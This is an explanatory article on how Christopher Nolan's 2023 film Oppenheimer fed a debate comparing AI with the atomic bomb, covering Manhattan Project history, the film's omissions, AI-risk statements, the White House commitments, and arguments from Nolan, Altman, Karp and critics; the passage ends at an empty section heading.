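# Oppenheimer and the comparison of AI with the atomic bomb, July to August 2023

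## The film, the bomb and the AI debate of July 2023

Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* is a three-hour film about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. It opened in the United States and Britain on 21 July 2023. By then there was a loud public argument about artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT eight months earlier, and in May several hundred researchers and executives had signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. On the day the film opened, the White House announced safety promises by seven AI companies. Over that summer Nolan, some AI executives and many commentators compared AI with the atomic bomb, while critics rejected the comparison. Both sides argued from the history of the bomb, which the film tells only in part.

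### The Manhattan Project and Oppenheimer

In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin D. Roosevelt that research on nuclear chain reactions might lead to very powerful bombs. He added that German physicists were working on uranium and that Germany had stopped selling it. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build such a bomb, began in 1942 and formally ended in 1946. It was named after the Manhattan Engineer District, the office the Army set up on 13 August 1942 to run the work. That September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, in charge. According to a Department of Energy timeline, plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium isotopes, reactors at Hanford, Washington, produced plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. Over 600,000 people worked on the project, according to Alexandra Levy's article for the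 American Historical Association (2023), and some did not know they were helping to make a new kind of bomb.

Oppenheimer was an odd choice to direct Los Alamos. Born in New York in 1904, he had made his name at Berkeley as a theorist and teacher. Groves appointed him even though he knew little about equipment, had never run a large organisation, and had left-wing friends who worried the security officers. The biography published by the Department of Energy rates him an excellent director, partly because he let scientists at the laboratory discuss their work with one another as freely as secrecy allowed.

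The project's first bomb test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later. In Physics Today's *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer?* (2023), Ryan Dahn estimates that at least 110,000 people died, and warns that even this figure is probably biased. Some of the project's scientists had objected beforehand. The Franck Report of June 1945 proposed demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited island, and in July the physicist Leo Szilard and some 70 colleagues petitioned the president, Harry Truman, to give Japan a chance to surrender first. Neither document reached Truman.

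Unlike the objectors, Oppenheimer personally endorsed dropping the bombs on "urban areas" without warning, as the historian of nuclear weapons Alex Wellerstein (2023) points out in *Fact, Fiction, and the Father of the Bomb*. After Trinity, he suggested changing the designs to make more bombs from the scarce nuclear fuel. His campaign for restraint came after the war, which makes him an awkward model of a scientist who spoke up in time.

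Oppenheimer did campaign after the war. He helped shape the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, a plan for international control of atomic energy, and in 1947 he became chairman of the main advisory committee to the new Atomic Energy Commission. There he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than those of 1945. His opposition weakened when a new design made the weapon look workable, and he called it "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that." In 1954 the commission revoked his security clearance after a hearing on his left-wing associations and his resistance to the hydrogen bomb, which ended his role in government policy. President Lyndon Johnson gave him the Enrico Fermi Award, the commission's highest honour, in 1963, and he died in 1967. The government vacated the 1954 decision only in December 2022, seven months before the film's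 release. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm wrote that the process had been flawed and had violated the commission's own regulations.

### What the film tells

Nolan took most of his material from *American Prometheus*, the 2005 biography by Kai Bird and Martin J. Sherwin, and he has said that he wrote the script in the first person, from Oppenheimer's point of view. The black-and-white scenes instead follow Lewis Strauss, the Atomic Energy Commission chairman who engineered the loss of Oppenheimer's security clearance. The story moves back and forth in time, covering Oppenheimer's student days in Cambridge, his early years as a professor at Berkeley, the Manhattan Project, the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950, and the 1954 hearing. It also cuts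 to the 1959 Senate hearing on Strauss's appointment to the cabinet. In *A Manhattan Project historian comments on 'Oppenheimer'*, the Manhattan Project historian Chris Griffith (2023) suspects that many viewers thought the two hearings were simultaneous.

By telling the story this way, the film leaves out much of the history. Oak Ridge and Hanford, where most of the industrial effort went, are represented mainly by marbles that Oppenheimer drops into glass bowls to show how much uranium and plutonium is ready. Griffith doubts that viewers get any sense of the project's scale. The dead of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are almost entirely absent. When the Los Alamos scientists look at photographs of the destruction, the camera stays on Oppenheimer's face. Levy, writing for the American Historical Association, adds to the list of people left out the families who lost their land to the laboratory and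 those who lived downwind of the test site. The film shows a group of brilliant physicists and the conscience of one of them, which is much easier to compare to a present-day AI company than a wartime government project with factories in several states would be.

The film also changes Oppenheimer's relation to power by showing officials who use his technical skill but ignore his advice, first over Japan and then after the war. Wellerstein considers this the most misleading part of the film. During the war, Oppenheimer helped choose targets and agreed with the officials around him. From the end of the war until 1953, when Dwight Eisenhower became president and made Strauss chairman, he had great influence on atomic policy, though he did not always get his way. The real Oppenheimer failed to get international control despite being an insider for over a decade, which makes his history a less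 tidy warning to AI researchers than the film's story, in which politicians shut scientists out after they build the weapon.

Some of the film's most quotable moments rest on weak evidence. In one, Oppenheimer tells Truman that he has blood on his hands, and Truman afterwards calls him a "crybaby". Dahn thinks the scene is largely accurate. But Griffith dates the insult to a letter Truman wrote almost a year later, and Wellerstein traces both remarks to stories Truman told after the event. Oppenheimer's rousing speech to a cheering crowd after Hiroshima comes from one man's recollection, written down decades later, which Wellerstein does not trust.

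Wellerstein thinks the film is centrally about Oppenheimer's complicated character and the destruction of the world, a subject that runs from the first images to the last scene. Griffith complains that Nolan made too much of atmospheric ignition, the wartime worry that an atomic explosion might set the air alight. The film never touches on AI, but its audience spent three hours watching a scientist who fears that his work may end the human race.

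### How many people saw it

In September, Fortune (2023) reported that nobody in the film industry had expected a long, talkative drama for adults to do so well at the height of summer. Its success was partly due to *Barbie*, Greta Gerwig's comedy about the doll, which opened on the same day. The mismatch between the films became a running joke, "Barbenheimer", and many people made a point of seeing both. *Barbie* was the bigger film, taking $162 million in North America on its first weekend and about $1.45 billion worldwide, according to The Numbers' *Barbie (2023)*. *Oppenheimer* had a budget of $100 million and took $82.5 million in North America on its first weekend and roughly $980 million worldwide, according to The Numbers' *Oppenheimer (2023)*.

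Fortune (2023) reported that *Oppenheimer* had taken $264.3 million in North America by 13 August, after four weekends. That is four fifths of its final total there, so most of its American audience saw it while the comparison with AI was in the news. In mid-September, Deadline's *‘Oppenheimer’ Crosses $900M At Global Box Office* (2023) listed it as the third-biggest film of the year worldwide and said it was about to become the highest-grossing film biography ever. By then the eighteen-year-old book *American Prometheus* had spent eleven weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list.

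The film won seven Oscars from thirteen nominations at the ceremony on 10 March 2024, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *The 96th Academy Awards*. They included Best Picture, Best Director for Nolan, and acting awards for Cillian Murphy, who played Oppenheimer, and Robert Downey Jr., who played Strauss.

### The AI debate before the film opened

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025), it became the fastest-growing technology product on record. It also turned a specialists' argument about the dangers of AI into a public one.

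The first big intervention was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check. The letter had over 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count later passed 31,000.

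The letter did not compare AI with the bomb. Its footnote on technologies that society has held back lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics, but not nuclear weapons. Days later, on 31 March, the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) made the comparison in an item on why the Franck Report and Szilard's petition were relevant today. The item took the Manhattan Project's dissenters, rather than Oppenheimer, as its historical model.

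Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Fortune (2023) reported that over 300 people had signed by the time of release. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. People from the nuclear field also signed, such as Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

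The sentence gives no probability or date, and it does not describe how AI might kill everyone. It ranks AI with nuclear war as a danger that deserves attention, which is a weaker claim than saying the two dangers are equally large. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was worded less carefully and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The press release quoted Oppenheimer on how the world would not be the same, and noted that he had later called for international coordination to avoid nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that people now needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. He also found the nuclear case encouraging, since the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. (Wellerstein takes a bleaker view, because several states keep enough weapons ready to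 destroy civilisation, which was Oppenheimer's worst nightmare.) The statement, the press release and Hendrycks's remarks all appeared seven weeks before *Oppenheimer* opened, so the film did not start the comparison between AI and the bomb.

Hollywood's screenwriters had been on strike since May and its actors since mid-July. Josh Weiss's *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own “Oppenheimer Moment”*, published the day before the film's release, noted that AI was a major sticking point in both disputes. The unions feared that studios would use AI to write scripts and copy performers' likenesses. They were worried about jobs rather than human extinction. The disputes meant that a director promoting any film in July 2023 was likely to be asked about AI, but Nolan's answers went well beyond the strikes.

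### The commitments of 21 July

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI came to the White House on the day of the film's release. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), summarised what they had agreed to. A longer White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), set out eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust.

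On safety, the companies promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their systems before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. The testers would check whether a model could help someone build biological, chemical or radiological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments. On security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the learned numbers needed to run them, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The last four promises, on trust, were looser. The companies would develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on bias and privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate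 change.

The White House commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Those commitments therefore did not cover the products people were using in July 2023. Four months after the pause letter asked laboratories not to train anything beyond GPT-4, the White House was agreeing with them on how they should test and publish such models.

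The other limit is that the document contains no penalty for breaking a promise and appoints nobody to check that the companies keep them. *Leading Technology Companies Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm Jones Day, described the commitments as non-binding. The administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, said that new laws and oversight would have to follow, and announced that it was preparing an executive order. The companies intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. On 12 September eight more companies joined, and the White House (2023) again described the promises as a bridge to government action.

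## What Nolan and AI developers said when they compared AI with the bomb

Nolan was using the bomb as a warning about technology before ChatGPT existed. His 2020 thriller *Tenet* includes a line about Oppenheimer and the fear that the Trinity test would set the atmosphere alight. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he told Mecklin (2023) that *Tenet* was about whether anyone can put dangerous knowledge away once it is out, and that the question was still open for him when he finished it. The two met in mid-May, and the interview appeared on 17 July. They discussed nuclear weapons rather than AI, and Nolan said that he does not make films to send a message. Other interviewers asked him about AI that summer, and he answered at length.

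### The Wired interview

Nolan spoke about AI at greatest length in a Wired interview by Streshinsky (2023), *The Apocalyptic Optimism of Christopher Nolan*. It was published by 21 June, when Paul (2023) summarised it in *Christopher Nolan draws parallels between AI and Oppenheimer in recent interview*. Streshinsky had just attended the TED conference in Vancouver, where many of the speakers on AI mentioned the bomb and one argued that only better AI weapons could keep order in the world. Nolan said of AI and the bomb, "It's not the same," but he called the bomb "the best analogy" for the dangers of releasing a new technology without thinking. He immediately added that he puts the bomb "in a class of its own" among technologies that have changed and endangered the world. His comparison is about how people behave when they release a new technology, and it does not depend on AI being as dangerous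 as a nuclear weapon.

He also thought that AI and the bomb had different origins. The physicists kept telling the government that the splitting of the atom was a fact of nature, which they had not created and could not hide, so somebody was going to use it. Nolan told Streshinsky that anyone would be "very hard-pressed" to argue this about AI, though he was sure some people would try. If he is right, AI developers cannot excuse themselves by saying their technology was coming anyway. But the distinction is less clear than he suggests. Fission is a fact of nature, but the bomb had to be manufactured, which took hundreds of thousands of people. And an AI researcher could reply that learning algorithms work because of mathematical facts that anybody might find.

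Nolan also doubted that nuclear-style controls would work for AI, though they were one of the main policies people drew from the comparison he had helped popularise. Building the first bombs was "a massive physical process", he said, which is why it is still easy to notice when a country tries it. He found this reassuring about nuclear weapons but did not think it applied to AI. In *Nolan highlights 'parallels' between Oppenheimer and AI experts* (2023), an interview The Guardian published on 22 July, he similarly called it "a bit tricky" to apply the principles of nuclear control to something that needs no huge industrial plant.

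Nolan worried most that people would use AI to escape blame. He told Streshinsky that companies already talk about "algorithms" to evade responsibility for what they do, and that they were starting to do the same with AI. If the public accepts that AI is all-powerful, he argued, generals and executives can say that the machine made the decision. He feared that we would give AI "godlike characteristics" and so "let ourselves off the hook", which he compared to the old habit of making false idols. He wanted people to treat AI as a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results. He expected "huge problems" if the law ever gave AI the status of a person, as it has in some respects with corporations.

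Nolan's position differed somewhat from that of the people who had signed the extinction statement three weeks before. He told Streshinsky about a newspaper article that had described the danger of ChatGPT as part of OpenAI's sales pitch, because everybody wants a product that might be too dangerous to release. Nolan said there was still a real danger, which he saw in "the abdication of responsibility". He was also irritated that few journalists had written about AI in weapons until a chatbot could do their own work. He was optimistic about AI as a tool, especially for visual effects, but noted that it raised serious questions about artists' rights.

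He distrusted technology companies that ask governments to regulate them. He called this "the oldest political trick in the book" and gave the examples of Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The companies know that elected officials cannot possibly understand such specialised matters, he said, so the request costs them little. He took a lesson from Oppenheimer here. Oppenheimer thought that scientists should work out how to control atomic energy, tried to do it from inside the establishment, and "still got crushed". Nolan therefore found it "very disingenuous" for today's inventors to say that they need regulating. (Oppenheimer's defeat looks simpler in this telling than it does in Wellerstein's, where he spends years as an influential insider.)

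Nolan supported regulating AI. About three weeks before the film opened, he had lunch with Christopher Grimes of the Financial Times, whose article *Director Christopher Nolan: 'Oppenheimer is absolutely a cautionary tale'* quotes him as saying that AI is "clearly" something that "needs to be regulated". He thought this would be difficult because technology companies operate across borders, often aggressively, and a single country cannot easily control them. He saw a parallel with Oppenheimer's plan for international arms control, which governments that feared losing sovereignty had resisted.

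### The New York panel and the headlines

Most of the widely reported quotations came from a discussion after a preview at the Whitby Hotel in New York. Chuck Todd of NBC's *Meet the Press* moderated it, and the other speakers were Kai Bird, the physicists Kip Thorne and Carlo Rovelli, and Thom Mason, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. It took place on Saturday 15 July, according to NBCUniversal's *Christopher Nolan Tells the Story of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023). An announcement the day before, NBCUniversal News Group's *Exclusive Interviews with Sens. Tammy Duckworth & Dan Sullivan This Sunday* (2023), also promised excerpts from a Saturday panel. Quartz (2023) reported that the event took place on 17 July with cast members on stage, but their presence is unlikely because the actors' union was already on strike.

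Todd asked what Silicon Valley should learn from the film, and Nolan answered, "the concept of accountability." He complained of companies that had spent fifteen years "bandying about words like 'algorithm'" to avoid responsibility for what their software did, according to *Christopher Nolan wants Oppenheimer to be a cautionary tale for Silicon Valley* (2023) in The Verge, whose reporter was in the room. He said this was "terrifying" when applied to AI. He expected AI to enter defence systems and eventually be in charge of nuclear weapons. He said "we're doomed" if people could then claim that the AI was a separate entity from whoever programmed and used it.

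In Variety's version of these remarks, Nolan also mentioned "people in my business", so he was partly complaining about Hollywood. He then said the strikes came from the same problem of accountability. For Nolan, a studio that blames an algorithm is doing the same thing as an army that blames one.

When Todd asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer as their understanding of physics advanced, Nolan replied that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this right now as their Oppenheimer moment". He said they were looking to Oppenheimer's story to learn what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended consequences. Asked whether Silicon Valley really thought that way, Nolan answered with a chuckle, "They say that they do." He called that helpful and hoped it would continue, but told the audience that Oppenheimer's story had no easy answers. At most,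 Weiss reported, it could make people "take a breath" and ask who was accountable.

The headlines left out most of this caution. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2023) presented a phrase that Nolan had attributed to researchers as his own view. Variety's headline, which survives in Emanuel Levy's *'Terrifying Possibilities' as AI Reaches 'Oppenheimer Moment'* (2023), did the same and applied "terrifying" to the technology, although Nolan had used the word about people who disown what their technology does. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought that he agreed with the AI companies' warnings about extinction, but he doubted the companies' sincerity.

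After making the claim about researchers at lunch with the Financial Times, Nolan repeated it to the news agency AFP on 20 July. In August he told Fresh Air, the NPR interview programme, that "a lot of the researchers in AI" talked this way, according to NPR's *'Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world'* (2023). He gave no names on any of the three occasions for which a full report survives. The phrase predates the film's publicity. Quartz traces its use for AI to a February 2018 speech by the software engineer Alan Cooper, who meant the moment when designers realise that people are using their product in ways they never wanted. Cooper's example was an algorithm that turns out to be racist, a much smaller harm than human extinction.

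### What developers had said about the Manhattan Project

It is easy to believe that Nolan's unnamed researchers exist, because people who build AI had been comparing their work to the Manhattan Project for years. The earliest well-documented comparisons, though, are about ambition. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. The email became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails reproduced it in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that since it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth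 a conversation", and OpenAI was founded that December.

Altman used "Manhattan Project" to mean getting many of the best fifty or so people in the field to work on one thing. His plan was otherwise nothing like the original: a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, the staff would earn start-up pay if it worked, and the organisation would "aggressively support all regulation". His argument for starting, though, was very close to the argument of 1939. Einstein had warned Roosevelt that German physicists might build the bomb first. Altman was worried about where AI would lead, and he wanted to build it because Google might otherwise do so first.

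Altman made the comparison again over dinner with a New York Times reporter in 2019, and the newspaper printed it at the end of March 2023, days after the pause letter. Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* (2023) quotes the passage. Altman said the Manhattan Project was on the scale of OpenAI, "the level of ambition we aspire to". The headline's reference to "nuclear warfare" is misleading, because he was talking about the size of the undertaking. He then paraphrased Oppenheimer, saying, "Technology happens because it is possible."

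Oppenheimer was talking about scientific discovery. He said that the deep things in science are not found because they are useful, and that "they are found because it was possible to find them". This is plausible, since if a fact about the atom is there, some physicist will sooner or later come across it. Altman changed the meaning by applying the sentence to technology, which needs money, staff and a decision to go ahead, any of which people can withhold. Nolan would presumably object in the same way, given what he told Wired about fission and AI. Altman's version also fits the history of the bomb badly, because fission was public knowledge in 1939 and only one country had built a bomb by 1945.

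Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, borrowed a different line. In 1954 Oppenheimer told the hearing on his security clearance that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, the New York Times reported that he used to paraphrase this remark when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, but had stopped. This is the best evidence for what Nolan was describing, because Hinton was a leading researcher who had used Oppenheimer's words to discuss his own responsibility and had changed his mind about it.

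In *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, published in Scientific American after Hinton won the 2024 physics prize, the mathematician Y Cooper objects that the line Hinton used is false as a generalisation. Lise Meitner, who helped to discover fission, refused to join the Manhattan Project, and Joseph Rotblat left it when the German threat had gone. By Cooper's account, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for that reason, so the remark still describes most of the people at Los Alamos fairly well. But it fails as an excuse, because the others had a choice too, as Meitner and Rotblat did.

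By this time OpenAI was also drawing on the history of the bomb after 1945. On 22 May 2023 Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI projects, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They suggested that it could track computing power and energy use. Such tracking would partly address Nolan's point about detection, because training the largest models takes many chips and a lot of electricity, although copying a finished model does not. But the proposal was a request for regulation from an AI company, and Nolan had a low opinion of such requests.

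Many developers also knew the history from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, an admired account of the physics and politics that was a favourite at AI companies before the film came out. Its popularity makes it more likely that Nolan heard what he says he heard. But we can't tell from the book's popularity which part of the story influenced readers most, and it has plenty to offer someone who simply wants to run a great scientific project.

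### Reactions to the film and later remarks

When the film opened, Altman wrote on Twitter that he had hoped it would inspire a generation of children to become physicists but that it "really missed the mark", according to NDTV's *Open AI CEO Feels 'Oppenheimer' Failed To Inspire Children To Be Physicists* (2023). He added "let's get that movie made!" and praised *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about the founding of Facebook, for inspiring start-up founders. Business Today's *Oppenheimer fails to impress ChatGPT maker Sam Altman and Twitter-owner Elon Musk* reported that he mentioned *Apollo 11*, a documentary made from NASA's own footage, in another post. Musk replied "Indeed" to Altman's first post. He also joked about the film's length, according to Republic World's *Oppenheimer fails to impress OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, Elon Musk*.

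Others reacted as Altman did. Reboot's *On Oppenheimer* describes a private screening in San Francisco that one of its writers attended with engineers, researchers and start-up people, several of whom asked afterwards why there had not been more physics and engineering. It would be unfair to read too much into a weekend's posts and some conversation after a film, especially as Altman had signed the extinction statement in May. Still, these viewers had just seen a film about a scientist's guilt and wanted more science, so the limited trust Nolan expressed in "They say that they do" seems reasonable.

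Others in the field did want to discuss the ethics. At the end of August the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had worked at Los Alamos in the 1990s, published *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), expanded from a talk he gave before a private screening attended by many people who work on AI. The organiser had chosen him because he knew both Los Alamos and AI. In the press, meanwhile, the comparison came to centre on Sam Altman, whom New York magazine profiled in September under the headline *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023).

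Nolan was still discussing AI in November, when he collected an award from the Federation of American Scientists in Washington and argued briefly on stage with Senator Todd Young about regulating AI. The next day Andersen (2023) interviewed him for The Atlantic, in *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology*, and asked why he had never made a film about AI. Nolan thought Stanley Kubrick had more or less said everything there was to say in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He described Oppenheimer as a very ethical person with a gift for rationalising. Someone so clever, he said, "can find a way to make anything make sense". He was referring to Oppenheimer's idea that nobody would really understand the bomb until somebody used it.

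Altman returned to the Manhattan Project in July 2025, on a podcast with the comedian Theo Von. He talked about the scientists who watched the Trinity test and asked themselves what they had done, and he thought AI developers might be having a similar experience. In 2015 and 2019 he had admired the project for its talent and scale, but now he was using the comparison in the sense that Nolan had attributed to researchers in 2023.

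By the summer of 2026 Nolan was president of the Directors Guild of America and was promoting his film of the *Odyssey*. His remarks on AI were now largely about art. He said that AI could never replace human creativity (Lauber, 2026, *Christopher Nolan dispara contra la IA*) and that it was arriving at "exactly the wrong time" for film-making (Lindsay, 2026, *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*). On 19 July (the date given by Kwon, 2026, in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo), the French YouTube interviewer Hugo Travers asked him whether AI might be a Trojan horse. Nolan laughed and said that the horse was made of glass and everybody already knew the Greeks were inside.

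He told Travers he had never seen the public reject a fast-moving technology so completely, and he was pleased about it, Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. He called the suspicion healthy, particularly among young people, and thought people should also be suspicious of the motives of whoever was offering the technology.

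## The arguments for and against the comparison

### Karp's case for AI weapons

Four days after the film opened, the New York Times published Alexander Karp's essay "Our Oppenheimer Moment: The Creation of A.I. Weapons". Karp heads Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for the American military and intelligence agencies. Karp (2023) begins by saying that the newest language models are powerful and that even their builders do not know how they work. In one of his examples, researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Earlier models had failed, but GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book and resting the laptop on top. Karp concedes that fears about such systems are "not unjustified", especially if weapons come to depend on them.

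Karp still thinks a halt would be a mistake, because America's adversaries would not join in. He also argues that a country that hesitates over military AI will be weaker in negotiations, citing the game theorist Thomas Schelling's view that the power to hurt is bargaining power. He concludes that the United States should build AI weapons, and that Silicon Valley's engineers should drop objections to military work like those staff at Google and Microsoft raised in 2018 and 2019. But he wants engineers and regulators to keep AI from connecting itself to electrical grids, air traffic control, and defence and intelligence networks. AI weapons would presumably run on defence networks, so it isn't obvious how this limit fits with the rest of the essay. He seems to want AI in those networks, but with people in command of it.

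Karp acknowledges that Palantir has "a stake in this debate" because governments use its software to select targets and plan missions. He adds that the company's interests and the country's are fundamentally aligned, but a sceptical reader would want proof of this. The next day Meyer (2023), in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, warned readers about self-interest in such appeals. He noted that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had also opposed a pause and also had money in military AI. Meyer allowed that China's progress might justify closer ties between the industry and the Pentagon, but said that no decisive evidence of this was public. He also thought American technology firms could lose the trust of allied countries through such ties.

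Nolan had used "Oppenheimer moment" for when scientists ask what they owe the world. Karp used it for when a country decides whether to go ahead, and he argued that it should. He ends with Einstein's letter of 1939 rather than with Hiroshima or the 1954 hearing. The letter is an awkward precedent because Germany's project was nowhere near a working weapon when the war ended, as the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina point out in their 2019 essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. The Allied scientists could not have known that, and their fear of a German bomb was reasonable but wrong. Someone who takes 1939 as a model for AI should allow for the same mistake about China.

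In the Marketplace interview *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews drew a different lesson about rivals. The physicist Niels Bohr had begged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb, because he thought secrecy would breed mistrust and an arms race. Matthews suggested that countries could similarly tell one another who is buying AI chips and who is training which models. Karp may be right that rivals would refuse to pause, but he does not consider whether they would agree to inspections.

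### What the physicists knew in 1942

Martin and Halina's main objection is that the bomb's designers started with the hard science already done. Physicists had studied atoms and nuclei for about half a century, and by 1942 they understood the principles of fission. The problems that remained were difficult but clear, such as how to separate the rare explosive form of uranium from the common one. The Trinity test then showed clearly that the project had succeeded. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, and they don't agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

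The bomb project was less certain in 1942 than this suggests. The computer scientist Boaz Barak points out that the government approved it mainly on pen-and-paper calculations, before anyone had produced a chain reaction or shown that factories could separate the materials in quantity (Barak 2023, *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*). The scientists then ran into many unexpected obstacles. But Barak agrees with the critics that AI is harder to predict. Physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed and roughly how plutonium would behave before any plutonium existed, whereas nobody can say in advance what a much larger AI model will be able to do.

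The lack of a theory has mattered less for building AI than Martin and Halina expected. They warned that a crash programme would be a risky investment where the principles were unknown, and noted that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's cost, which they put at $30 billion in 2019 money. Companies went ahead anyway, and Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Fortune reported that October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*. The objection about cost is therefore out of date, but the objection about prediction still holds. It matters a good deal for safety, because engineers who cannot forecast what a system will do cannot easily prepare for it.

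### One weapon or a technology with many uses

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, replied to Karp within days in *No, We Aren't in an Oppenheimer Moment for AI*. Omaar argues that an atomic bomb either goes off and causes immense destruction or does not and leaves the world as it was, whereas AI has many possible results that depend on how people use it. A language model might suggest a biological weapon, but it might also help to design a medicine. Omaar therefore thinks policymakers do not face an all-or-nothing choice and should promote the use of AI as well as limit its risks. Omaar still agrees with Karp that the United States should keep developing AI because its adversaries will.

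Matthews makes a similar distinction between fission, which changed how people get energy and not much else, and AI, which he sees as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the telephone. He expects this to make AI harder to regulate, since people will not want to hold back something so useful. Martin and Halina also prefer electricity as a model, specifically the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal. People argued over who should control the grid, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Martin and Halina admit that the grid is a duller comparison, but they think some dullness would be good for AI.

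Omaar is too quick to say that an unused bomb changes nothing. Nuclear weapons have shaped world politics for eighty years, though no one has used one in war since 1945, and Schelling's point about the power to hurt explains how. The fairer comparison may be with fission as a whole, which in the 1940s promised cheap power as well as bombs. AI and the bomb still differ in their range of uses, which rules out simply copying policies for a weapon but doesn't make the worst uses of AI any less bad.

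### State secrecy and private companies

The Manhattan Project could put many of the world's best physicists under military secrecy because refugees from Europe had gathered in America and the country was at war. Martin and Halina doubt that most people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI want the government to take experts from their jobs and shut them in a remote laboratory. AI companies compete for profit and staff. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that private firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

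Some critics think private ownership makes the comparison more alarming. On the day after the film's release, Emily Gorcenski, who trained as an engineer, rejected the idea that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, but feared lost jobs, a ruined culture and an opaque technology wholly in private hands (Gorcenski, in *Oppenheimer and AI*). Gorcenski thought AI might go "far past the level of the bomb" in concentrating wealth and power. Gorcenski also argued that the Manhattan Project's scientists at least had the Nazis to worry about, while AI researchers were working for money. That is unfair to the researchers who joined AI companies out of concern for safety, though it reasonably describes the companies' investors.

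Martin and Halina do find one strong similarity, which is that the people who invent a technology usually have little say in how others use it. The Franck Report predicted an arms race but did not stop the bombing of Japan. An AI researcher who objects to a product has to persuade a chief executive rather than a general, and may have no more success. Gorcenski gives the examples of Timnit Gebru and Frances Haugen, who criticised Google and Facebook as employees and soon no longer worked there.

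### Uranium and chips

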